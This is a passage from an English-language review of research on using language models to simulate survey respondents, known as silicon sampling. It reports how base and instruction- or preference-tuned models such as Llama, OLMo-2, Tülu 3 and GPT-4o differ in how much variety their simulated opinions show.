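*Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a set of French reading notes, quotes passages of the preprint that support this reading. In these passages, Boelaert and colleagues write that the errors came mainly from the small variance of the answers, and that social factors only marginally affected the answers. Silicon sampling could not correct such errors, because it changes the mix of backstories, which has little effect if the answers hardly depend on them. Adjusting for a liberal lean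 would not work either, because it would make the answers to some questions more accurate and others less so.

This appears to contradict the ChatGPT results, in which party made too much difference. At least part of the conflict arises because the backstories in *Machine Bias* did not include party or ideology. When Bisbee and colleagues removed the political traits from their descriptions, errors rose sharply for politically charged groups, including the parties and Muslims. Removing the demographic traits made almost no difference. ChatGPT therefore responded strongly to political labels and weakly to most other information, which is consistent with both sets of results.

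### Accurate predictions of experiments

The most favorable evidence came from a 2024 working paper on GPT-4, which is also an aligned model. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to see different material, such as a persuasive message, and compare the groups' average answers. GPT-4 simulated people who had seen each version, and the difference between the simulated averages served as its prediction. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results across 476 effects from 105,165 participants, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

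A model can predict an effect correctly while getting the underlying opinions wrong, because an effect is the difference between two averages. Suppose 50 percent of people support a policy without a message and 56 percent support it after reading one. A model that predicts 70 and 76 percent is wrong about support by 20 points but right about the effect. The model also does not need a realistic spread of answers around each average to predict the effect correctly.

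A high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation at 0.85. The economist Steve Bickley reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature*. In the published version, the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-4 had evidently learned a lot about which messages change people's answers, but that is different from reproducing how opinion divides within a group.

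### Why these studies could not isolate tuning

None of the three teams compared a model with its own untuned version. Bisbee and colleagues knew that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made ChatGPT reluctant to rate social groups, so they wrote their prompt to get around this. They also repeated some of the analysis on GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B-Instruct, but not on Falcon's untuned base version.

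Comparing Bisbee and colleagues' results with those for GPT-3 would not solve the problem. Argyle and colleagues had used a model with different pretraining, given it first-person backstories, asked about voting and measured the probabilities of individual tokens. Bisbee and colleagues used second-person descriptions and ratings that the model wrote out. Any of these differences could have changed the results.

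Even two aligned models from the same company can perform very differently. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both tuned by OpenAI, to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. So when an aligned model does better or worse than an older base model, the cause may be a difference in capability rather than tuning.

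Lyman and colleagues thought the conflicting results had many causes, including model size, prompts, training data and the standards researchers applied. They suspected that tuning was an important cause that social scientists had largely overlooked.

### Six models with and without tuning

Lyman and colleagues published their article in *Sociological Methods & Research*, in the same issue as *Machine Bias*. They used open models because developers often release these in both base and aligned versions. They chose two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), two of Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each aligned model started as the base model it was compared with, so differences in size or pretraining could not explain the results. But developers rarely publish everything they do during tuning, so the comparison measures the combined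 effect of each company's methods, not the separate effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning.

Study 1 tested whether the models could stay in role when completing sentences such as the one about a Republican who dislikes Democrats. Identities came from five categories: gender, race or ethnicity, religion, sexuality and political party. Each person judged a group from the same category, so an atheist might give an opinion of Muslims, and the attitude was "like", "dislike" or "neither like nor dislike". The researchers added favorite colors as a category that tuning was unlikely to target. Each of the 12 models completed 450 combinations once, producing 5,400 texts.

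Because the prompt states the attitude, the researchers could judge the answer without human data. For example, a model had to answer as an atheist who dislikes Muslims, without having to estimate how many atheists do. Algorithmic fidelity requires this ability, but a model can have it and still produce each opinion far too often or too rarely.

GPT-4o coded every text by answering seven yes-or-no questions. To check its work, three people coded 450 of the texts using the same instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, was 0.75. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth coder lowered it only to 0.73, so GPT-4o agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

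### How the prompt changed the failures

The base models received only the unfinished sentence. The aligned models received it in three forms: alone, after a request to complete it, and after a longer request to complete it without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant.

With the sentence alone, aligned models moralized in about 40 percent of texts and base models in about 1 percent. The longer request removed most of the assistant language, but refusals became more common. Lyman and colleagues suggest that a model refuses more often when the prompt forbids it to add comments.

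The instruction therefore replaced some of the commentary with missing answers, and anyone who checked only for assistant language would overestimate how well it worked. The researchers deliberately tested only these simple variations and did not search for the best prompt, so they did not establish how many of the failures careful prompting could prevent.

### The missing dislike

To compare the content of the opinions, Lyman and colleagues used the aligned models' answers to the longest prompt, which were generally the most similar to the base models' answers. Both types of model gave an opinion more than 70 percent of the time, but the rate was over 13 percentage points higher for base models. Base models were consistent with the attitude in the prompt nearly 80 percent of the time, while the rate for aligned models was almost 20 percentage points lower. About a third of texts from base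 models contained a negative statement about the target group, compared with about 9 percent of texts from aligned models. Under 1 percent of texts from aligned models contained more serious prejudice.

A third of the prompts stated a dislike, so a model that always stayed in role should have produced negative texts about a third of the time. The base models were close to that rate. Even if all the aligned models' negative texts came from those prompts, the models would have expressed the stated dislike in only about 27 percent of their responses to them.

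The difference between base and aligned models was much smaller when the person liked the group. For neutral attitudes, aligned models were slightly better than base models at giving an opinion and at matching the prompt. Losing mostly hostile answers shrinks the differences between simulated groups, as selective refusals do, whereas failures spread evenly over all three attitudes would mainly have reduced the number of usable answers. For example, if 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of another dislike some minority, and a model expresses only 27 percent of that dislike, the simulated shares are about 8 and 3 percent, and the difference falls from 20 points to about 5.

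The effect of tuning also depended on the category. For political parties, base and aligned models were almost equally likely to give an opinion and to be consistent with the prompt. Favorite colors, which the researchers included as a harmless baseline, produced some of the largest gaps between the two. For example, aligned models were much less willing to offer an opinion of people whose favorite color is green. This suggests their reluctance extends well beyond the groups that safety guidelines usually protect. They may have learned to avoid judging people by a single trait, with politics as an exception because people so often criticize parties. Lyman and colleagues conclude that aligned models avoid negativity fairly consistently across topics, but their willingness to express an opinion varies.

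### Opinions about cargo shorts

The researchers then repeated all 5,400 completions with prompts that described the same people and attitudes but asked for an opinion about cargo shorts instead. They chose this topic because people often have strong views on it that should have little to do with religion, race or party.

The differences between base and aligned models were now much smaller, and there was no significant difference in negative or harmful content. Aligned models were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to be consistent with the prompt. So the aligned models could still complete a sentence and speak as someone else, and their reluctance in the main test depended on the subject, which was other people.

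Lyman and colleagues also connect this result with earlier research in which base models had trouble portraying people with unusual combinations of views, and aligned models did better. This would help in simulating, for example, a conservative who supports strict environmental laws. The control shows that aligned models can handle an unrelated topic, but an opinion about cargo shorts does not conflict with anyone's religion or party, so the result is only weak evidence that these models can portray someone whose opinions seem to clash.

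### The four-word task on twelve models

Study 1 had no human answers for comparison. For Study 2, Lyman and colleagues repeated the 2022 task in which people and GPT-3 each described Democrats and Republicans in four words. They gave the models the ideology, party, socioeconomic status, age and gender of 1,322 respondents from the original human survey. Every model wrote two lists per respondent, one about each party.

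Refusals fell below 0.1 percent for both types of model, although the task invited insults. This fits the finding in Study 1 that tuning had less effect on willingness to give an opinion for party than for any other category.

The aligned models were better at following the format. Five of the six base models wrote four words and then kept going. Mistral 7B added sentences about the person's background, and the larger Llama 3 usually added the task of describing the other party. The sixth, the smaller Gemma 2, usually stopped after one word. Four of the aligned models wrote exactly four words and stopped. Mixtral explained each of its words, and the smaller Gemma 2 still usually gave only one.

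GPT-4o extracted the first four words from each answer. The researchers dropped both versions of the smaller Gemma 2, which left five pairs. Much of the difficulty with the base models was therefore in cleaning up their output, and a length limit would have prevented most of the extra text.

GPT-4o then coded the lists from both the models and the human respondents. The effects of tuning on the content were mixed:

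| Feature of the lists | Change with tuning | Match with the human lists |
|---|---|---|
| References to social groups | Fewer | Better |
| How easily GPT-4o could identify the author's party | Easier | Better in every pair except Llama 3 8B |
| Positive and negative tone | More positive, less negative | Errors in the opposite direction |
| Extreme language | Less | Worse |
| Extra hostility toward Republicans compared with Democrats | Much less | Worse |

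Partisanship became easier to recognize in the answers, which improves backward continuity, the criterion that a reader should be able to infer the backstory from the answer. In 2022, GPT-3 did worse than people on this criterion and mentioned social groups too often. Tuning appears to have reduced both problems in the newer models.

The results for tone are harder to call an improvement. The base models were more negative than people, and tuning overcorrected, making the aligned models more positive than people. The base models' language was already less extreme than people's, and the aligned models' language was even less extreme.

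Both the human respondents and the base models used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. The difference was much smaller in the aligned models. Treating the parties evenly may be desirable in an assistant, but a researcher who used these models to compare hostility toward the two parties would miss much of the difference.

A list of words can be recognizably partisan without being hostile. In an invented example, a simulated Republican who describes Democrats as "liberal", "urban", "pro-choice" and "regulators" is easy to identify as a Republican, but a real one might have written "corrupt", "lazy", "liars" and "socialists". Tuning can therefore make simulated partisans easier to tell apart while making them seem to dislike each other less than real partisans do.

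### How far the comparison can be trusted

In Study 2, the base and aligned versions of each model received different prompts. The base models received first-person statements, such as "I am female," while the aligned models received second-person statements, such as "You are male," and an instruction to answer as that person. Bisbee and colleagues had found that, with ChatGPT, first-person descriptions produced less exaggerated polarization than second-person ones but larger errors overall.

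The change in wording could therefore explain part of the improvement in recognizable partisanship. It is less likely to explain the milder tone, since second-person wording had made ChatGPT's answers more polarized. The problem is difficult to avoid because an identical prompt puts one type of model at a disadvantage, as Study 1 showed, and adapting the prompt to each type introduces another difference.

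Using GPT-4o as the coder is a smaller concern, because it coded both the human and the simulated lists. If it labeled too many words extreme, the error would affect both and largely cancel in the comparison. The error would not cancel as easily if GPT-4o rated criticism of one party more severely than criticism of the other, and models and people criticized the parties in different words.

The match with people was limited for both base and aligned models. Lyman and colleagues write that their results give only limited support to silicon sampling with these models and prompts, and that other models or prompts might do better. Their models were fairly small and now belong to an older generation. Closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic may have been the strongest simulators at the time, but the researchers could not measure how tuning affected them because the base versions were unavailable.

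Study 2 also compared only the percentage of lists with each feature, not how much the lists varied within subgroups. It therefore shows that tuning changes the content of simulated opinions, but not how much tuning contributed to the lack of variation that Bisbee and colleagues and Boelaert and colleagues had found.

### Choosing a model by research goal

Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor aligned models are always better for social science, and that the choice should depend on what a researcher needs from the model.

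Some projects need a model to express one particular viewpoint, for example as a participant in a conversation with human subjects. The researcher should test how often each candidate model expresses that viewpoint when asked. The test requires no human data, because the model does not have to express the view as often as people do. A base model may be the better choice for hostile opinions that tuning tends to suppress. An aligned model may be better if accuracy matters more, because it may invent fewer facts.

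Other projects need text with a fixed structure, such as a made-up news article of a certain length, and aligned models were generally better at producing it. Researchers should set rules for acceptable outputs beforehand, then check a batch from each model against them.

Simulating a population is the most demanding use, because the model has to get both the format and the distribution of opinions right. Lyman and colleagues recommend first checking that a model can express the full range of attitudes, as in Study 1, and then comparing its answers with those of a human sample on the same questions. They expect no type of model to perform best consistently, so they advise testing several.

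They consider even a small human sample essential. It can reveal a large error cheaply, but it cannot confirm that a simulation is accurate. A sample of 100 respondents would clearly show a 20-point error but not a 5-point one. The uncertainty is greater within each subgroup, where many of the errors in these studies appeared.

Lyman and colleagues want social scientists to build shared tests so that each team doesn't have to start over. These tests would be like BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that computer scientists use to evaluate language models. They could measure whether a model tracks changes in attitudes over time, reproduces the effects of experiments, or represents particular subpopulations. Lyman and colleagues also suggest that social scientists help tune models, and perhaps eventually build one for their own research.

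## 2025 to 2026: finding where in training the variety of answers is lost

Lyman and colleagues did not measure the effect of each tuning stage separately or how much answers varied within groups. From late 2025, several teams measured variety directly, and some used models whose developers had published a version after each stage.

### SimBench: twenty datasets on one scale

Most earlier studies had tested one or two models, and each study used its own questions and measures, which made the results hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 existing datasets into one benchmark, with answers from people in more than 130 countries. Several are large opinion surveys, including OpinionQA and the European Social Survey. The rest include moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality questionnaires, ratings of jokes and general-knowledge quizzes. For each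 question, models had to predict what share of people chose each option, either in a whole population or in a group with one stated trait, such as an age range.

The score compares a model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split)).

A perfect match scores 100, an even split scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the match is worse than an even split would give. People's answers sometimes split evenly, which would make the denominator zero, so Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator with its average over all the questions in a dataset.

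Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an aligned model from Anthropic, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. The leading models did best on stated opinions. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, they often did worse than a guess that splits answers evenly among the options, as one would expect if tuning discourages such views. They also did worse on groups than on whole populations, and their scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice.

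### Where people agree and where they disagree

Hu and colleagues compared 13 aligned models with their base versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum), which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly over all the options.

Where people largely agreed, the aligned versions scored up to 40 points higher than the base model. Their advantage shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942), and above a normalized entropy of about 0.8 the base model scored higher. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about 76/24. A 60/40 split has a normalized entropy of 0.97, so the base model usually simulated groups that divided this evenly better than the aligned versions did.

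Hu and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so a base model learns to cover the whole range. Preference tuning instead rewards a model for concentrating on one answer that scores well.

Some of this pattern comes from the score itself. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes to one question in a dataset and 95 percent say yes to the only other question. The average distance from an even split is (0.10 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.275. A model that always answers 50/50 scores 64 on the first question and −64 on the second, while one that always answers 90/10 scores −9 and 82. Switching from the first model to the second greatly raises the score where people agree and greatly lowers it where they disagree, although neither model distinguishes between the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that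 base models tend toward even answers, so these models' good results on divisive questions do not necessarily mean that they had learned how people divide.

Some questions with broad agreement also test knowledge rather than attitudes. In the general-knowledge quiz, for instance, people had to say whether Emily Dickinson was a famous poet. If most people know the answer, a model that gives it with confidence will do well on the item, but this has little to do with simulating opinion.

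### Two effects in opposite directions

Aligned models were better on average, even though tuning hurt them on divisive questions. To explain this, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Their intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's predicted distribution.

They fitted two regressions. The first estimated that tuning lowers the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The second estimated that, for models of the same type, each additional unit of entropy raises the score by 15.60 points, and tuning raises it by 6.46 points when entropy stays the same. Multiplying −0.11 by 15.60 gives the indirect effect through entropy, which is −1.74 points with unrounded figures. The total effect is 6.46 − 1.74 = +4.72 points. Hu and colleagues think the direct gain of 6.46 points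 probably comes from better instruction following, which would include paying more attention to the description of the group.

Both regressions controlled for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed. The causal reading still assumes that nothing else affects both entropy and score, but Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models and asked the aligned models to write out percentages. They did this because many aligned models scored far below zero when measured by token probabilities. The +6.46 therefore includes the benefit of a different way of answering. If the researchers had used token probabilities throughout, the total effect of tuning might well have been negative.

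The estimate of 15.60 also averages over questions on which entropy has opposite effects. More entropy makes a prediction more accurate when people disagree and less accurate when they agree, so a benchmark with more divisive questions would show a larger penalty for tuning.

Because the two effects oppose each other, studies of similar models can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. Studies that rely on averages or on questions with broad agreement will mostly show the gain, while those that examine the spread of opinion on divisive questions will mostly show the loss.

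Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, attribute much of the conflict to researchers treating two tasks as one. In emulation, a model answers as one person at a time and the researcher adds up the answers, as in silicon sampling. In estimation, the model states the percentages for the whole group. The team tested three base models and their aligned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy, for the general public and for six groups. The aligned models were generally better at estimation. In emulation, the base models came closer to the human answers in all 21 comparisons, with average total variation distances of 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.37 to 0.46 for the aligned models. However, dividing the answers evenly among the options scored 0.27, so by this measure the base models did little better than an even split.

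Differences between groups are better evidence that the base models had learned something about opinion, because evenly split answers would show no such differences. The base models reproduced which groups resembled each other fairly well (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75) but made the differences about 30 percent too small. The aligned models did worse on resemblance (0.35 to 0.59) and made the differences about twice their real size. In the *Population Fidelity* study, a recent aligned model had usually beaten an old base model on resemblance between groups. The base models do better when each aligned model is compared with its own base version, which suggests that the earlier result reflected the newer model's greater capability. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open where in tuning the variety disappears.

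### Drawing from a stated distribution

When the answers in a simulated survey vary too little, the model may have learned too little about public opinion, or it may fail to sample from what it has learned. To separate these two causes, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the distribution in the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, with one answer per request and 200 repetitions.

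GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction changed its choice but didn't produce a mix. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of runs. On some tasks, the gap between its two most likely answers at zero temperature was so large that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, far above the maximum of 2 that OpenAI's software allows.

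GPT-4o has no public base version, so Jang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of models from three smaller open families. They used five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even spread over five numbers and two uneven spreads over five numbers. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the aligned version for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

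With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.04 on average because of chance. A model that always gave the most common answer would score exactly 0.54, as the aligned Qwen model did on average. A model that ignored the percentages and chose evenly among the options would score about 0.20, like the three base models. The base models did respond to some requests, and Mistral's came within 0.03 of the 70/30 target. Overall, the test is stronger evidence that aligned models lose variety than that base models produce the right amount of it. The aligned Llama model was an exception, coming within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base version.

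The Mistral result is the most useful for explaining the cause because, according to public descriptions, its developer used only instruction tuning, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's distance from the targets still more than doubled, so preference tuning is not necessary for the loss. Instruction examples can also teach values, for instance through polite refusals, but a coin flip involves nothing to refuse and no group to protect. If "alignment" means instilling values such as harmlessness, it cannot be the whole cause.

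Training a model to answer requests may be enough to reduce the variety of its answers, possibly because instruction datasets usually pair each request with a single response and so rarely include different people's answers to the same request. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### One stage at a time

The Allen Institute for AI published its open OLMo-2 models after each training stage, which allowed a finer comparison. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program rather than a judge's preferences to evaluate the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems.

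For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average distance from the five targets was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning with DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Instruction tuning accounts for about 41 percent of the increase, preference tuning for 44 percent and RLVR for 15 percent. The formula for preference tuning predicts a loss at that stage, but it does not explain the almost equal loss during instruction tuning. Because each stage started from the result of the previous one, these shares depend on the order of the stages and do not show what DPO would have done to a base model directly.

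Jang and colleagues tested whether a long period of extra training is enough to reduce variety. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203 and far below the aligned version's 0.540. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training.

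They also scaled the effect of tuning up and down. Subtracting the base model's parameters from the tuned model's gives the change that tuning made. Adding a fraction α of this change back to the base model gives

parameters(α) = base + α × (tuned − base).

At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 the tuned model, and at α = 1.25 the change is a quarter larger than the one the developers made. Average distances from the targets were:

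| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, instruction tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.40 at α = 0 to 0.55 at α = 1.25 for OLMo-2, and from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5. Nobody trained the models at α = 1.25, so their errors could in principle reflect general damage. But the models became more certain, whereas damage would probably have made them less certain.

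This experiment also gave every version the same prompt, which corrects a weakness of the earlier comparisons, where base models received three worked examples and aligned models received a plain request in chat format. For OLMo-2, the result at α = 1 was almost the same with the shared prompt as in chat format (0.317 against 0.321). For Qwen2.5, it was 0.459 with the shared prompt and 0.540 in chat format, so roughly a quarter of the apparent effect of tuning came from the change of prompt.

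All the experiments that identify a cause used coins and numbers. Jang and colleagues also tested survey attitudes, but without comparing aligned models to their base versions. They gave GPT-4o five backstories and 20 OpinionQA questions and asked each question 50 times per backstory. In 57 of the 100 combinations it gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90 percent of the time. Each backstory listed only six traits, so it described many Americans who disagree with one another, rather than a single person who would mostly repeat an answer. Over 100 questions and 100 backstories, GPT-4o's average total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46, and three smaller aligned models scored between 0.44 and 0.53. Using the traits of the people who had answered each question did not reduce GPT-4o's distance (0.48).

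### The same stages on survey attitudes

A direct test on attitudes followed in September 2026, when Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) used six questions from the World Values Survey and respondents from 12 countries. The backstories were about 60 words long and covered religion, trust in other people and traditional or secular values, as well as age and sex. The models were the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and three versions of it from Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's openly published series of tuning stages.

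Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real answers, within each country and question. The ratio was 1.22 for the base model, 0.59 after instruction tuning, 0.64 after preference tuning and 0.60 after RLVR. Instruction tuning removed about half of the spread, and the later changes were small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a ratio of 0.59 means that the simulated answers had only about a third of the variance of the real ones.

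The temperature was zero, so each backstory produced one fixed answer, and all the spread came from differences between backstories. Instruction tuning therefore made the simulated answers of people with different backgrounds more alike, as well as stopping the model from varying its answer to a repeated question. The base model received its prompt in a different format, which may explain part of the change.

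The base model's answers varied more than people's, and its average error for individuals was larger than after instruction tuning (1.12 scale points against 0.93). But its overall distributions were closer to the human ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 against 0.71. Instruction tuning reduced the spread and raised the share of correctly predicted answers by only 0.9 points, to 51.2 percent, which is lower than the 52.6 percent achieved by always giving each question's most common answer. Meta's own aligned version of the same base model had a ratio of 0.71, so the amount of spread lost depends on the tuning method.

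### Factual questions and the case against preference tuning

Some researchers blame preference tuning more than instruction tuning for the loss of variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each. Software grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, and Liu counted how many questions had all ten answers in one group.

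In the Zephyr series, which starts from a Mistral base model, the share of such questions was 0 percent for the base model, 1.5 percent after instruction tuning and 4.0 percent after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the collapse. But the 1.5 and 4.0 percent represent three and eight questions, and the average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 with instruction tuning and then to 8.01 with DPO.

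A second series, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, had hardly any collapse. The share was 0 percent after instruction tuning and 0.5 percent, or one question, after DPO and RLVR. The average number of groups rose slightly in the later stages. At the other extreme, the share was 28.5 percent for an aligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 1.0 percent for its base version. Part of that gap depends on answer length. When Liu let the Qwen3 model write 200 tokens instead of 40, the share fell from 32 to 8 percent on a subset of 50 questions.

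Less variety can be an improvement on factual questions. All ten answers about eating watermelon seeds said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body, which is the answer a user would want every time. Loss of variety on such questions is therefore weak evidence about questions on which people legitimately differ.

The table compares results by stage. "Distance" is the total variation distance from the stated targets, "spread" is the ratio of standard deviations, and "distinct answers" is the average number of groups out of ten.

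| Study and model | Type of question | Measure | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | Coins and numbers | Distance | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Ziaei, Tülu 3 70B | Survey attitudes | Spread | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Liu, Zephyr 7B | Factual | Distinct answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | not used |
| Liu, Tülu 3 8B | Factual | Distinct answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | not tested separately | 9.31 |
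| Hu and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | Mixed human data | SimBench score | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, OLMo-2 13B | Mixed human data | SimBench score | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, OLMo-2 32B | Mixed human data | SimBench score | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Instruction tuning reduced variety in all four series where researchers measured it. Preference tuning reduced it further in two of them, but variety recovered slightly after preference tuning in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and after preference tuning and RLVR together in the smaller Tülu 3. RLVR made little difference wherever its effect was measured separately. Instruction tuning is therefore the best-supported explanation for the loss, though preference tuning can reduce variety further, depending on the model and the method.

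The SimBench scores measure accuracy rather than variety, and only the first step in each of those rows also involves a switch from token probabilities to written percentages. The effects of the later steps depend strongly on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell at every stage, in the same order as in Jang and colleagues' experiment on the same model. In the two larger models, preference tuning raised the score, by 30 points in one case. Conclusions from small models may therefore not apply to large ones, and the companies behind the strongest models do not release the intermediate versions needed to find out.

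### Whether base models are already narrow

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that tuning mostly reveals a narrowness that pretraining has already created. They first collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after every stage of tuning. Answers to the same request were already very similar after instruction tuning and became only slightly more similar after preference tuning and RLVR. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were also nearly the same at every stage. These findings agree with the survey results on when variety is lost, but the comparison did not include base models, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning created the similarity or revealed it.

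To find out, they tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they would test. The tuned model still favored one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the answers. When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it. The researchers had to repeat the food metaphor for time five to seven times before the model adopted it. A small amount of instruction tuning could thus strengthen an existing preference much more easily than create a new one.

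They also found the same narrowness in base models with no tuning. When a prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the Llama base model compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models called time a thief in 85 and 76 percent of cases. Placing three well-known metaphors before the request also made the answers more alike.

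These results show that a base model can produce both varied and uniform text, depending on the author the prompt suggests. A cheerful opening suggests an assistant, and assistants tend to write conventional metaphors. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which tuning selects one of the many characters a base model can play. On this reading, instruction tuning makes one narrow way of writing the default. The base model's simulated Republicans or churchgoers might not be as uniform, because a backstory suggests a different author.

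The argument that pretraining is responsible has other gaps. The favorite image sometimes changed between the Llama base model and Meta's aligned version, so tuning can also alter preferences. Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors on only five topics, tuned only one model and did not examine the pretraining data. Repetitive metaphors are also harmless, and a survey question with four fixed options leaves much less room for convention than a metaphor does. Still, a researcher doing silicon sampling might lose variety without any tuning by giving a base model a prompt that resembles a chat with an assistant.

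### Losses that tuning does not explain

Ordinary statistical methods lose variance too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 2024 election survey in Taiwan, giving three aligned models each respondent's background and answers to 28 questions and asking them to predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on other respondents to the same survey.

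The random forest predicted 58.3 percent of answers correctly, and the language models predicted between 47.6 and 52.1 percent. The standard deviation of the random forest's predictions was 0.72 times that of the real answers. The ratios for the language models were 0.67 for Gemma 3, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 and 0.85 for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. A simpler regression that used only demographic traits had a ratio of 0.38. So two of the three language models kept more of the variety than the random forest. Their prompts also included the population's real percentages for each question, which may have helped.

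Any method that makes a best guess about each person loses variance for the same reason as the majority model, which always gave a group's most common answer. For example, a method that returns the average answer for each background keeps only the variance between backgrounds. If backgrounds explain 19 percent of the variance, as Suchecki and Florès found for European attitudes, the standard deviation of the method's answers is √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the real answers. Silicon sampling needs a random draw rather than a best guess, and a language model that makes best guesses will lose variance whether or not tuning taught it to make them.

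This means that a low ratio in a single aligned model is not enough to show that tuning caused the loss of variance. The earlier experiments are still evidence that tuning contributed, because the aligned models lost more variance than their base versions on the same tasks.

Ku and colleagues also tested versions of the three models without safety training. If that training had been suppressing sensitive answers, removing it would have restored variety. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. The effect on accuracy was also inconsistent. On whether Taiwan should seek independence or unification with China, probably the most sensitive question in the survey, gpt-oss's share of correct answers fell from 28.2 to 18.6 percent, while Gemma 3's rose from 12.0 to 18.5 percent.

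Unlike the comparisons with base models, this test concerns attitudes, but it removes only safety training. The models could still follow instructions and answer as assistants. If instruction tuning causes most of the loss, there was little reason to expect that removing safety training alone would restore the variety.

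## 2025 to 2026: attempts to recover fidelity, and the risks they carry

Removing safety training did not reliably restore the variety of simulated answers, but researchers have had more success with other approaches. Some keep the aligned model and change the question. Others train it on survey results, or return to a base model and give it longer backstories. Each approach recovers part of algorithmic fidelity but has drawbacks. They also raise an ethical problem, because a model that represents people more faithfully will also reproduce more of their prejudices.

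### Asking for percentages instead of individual answers

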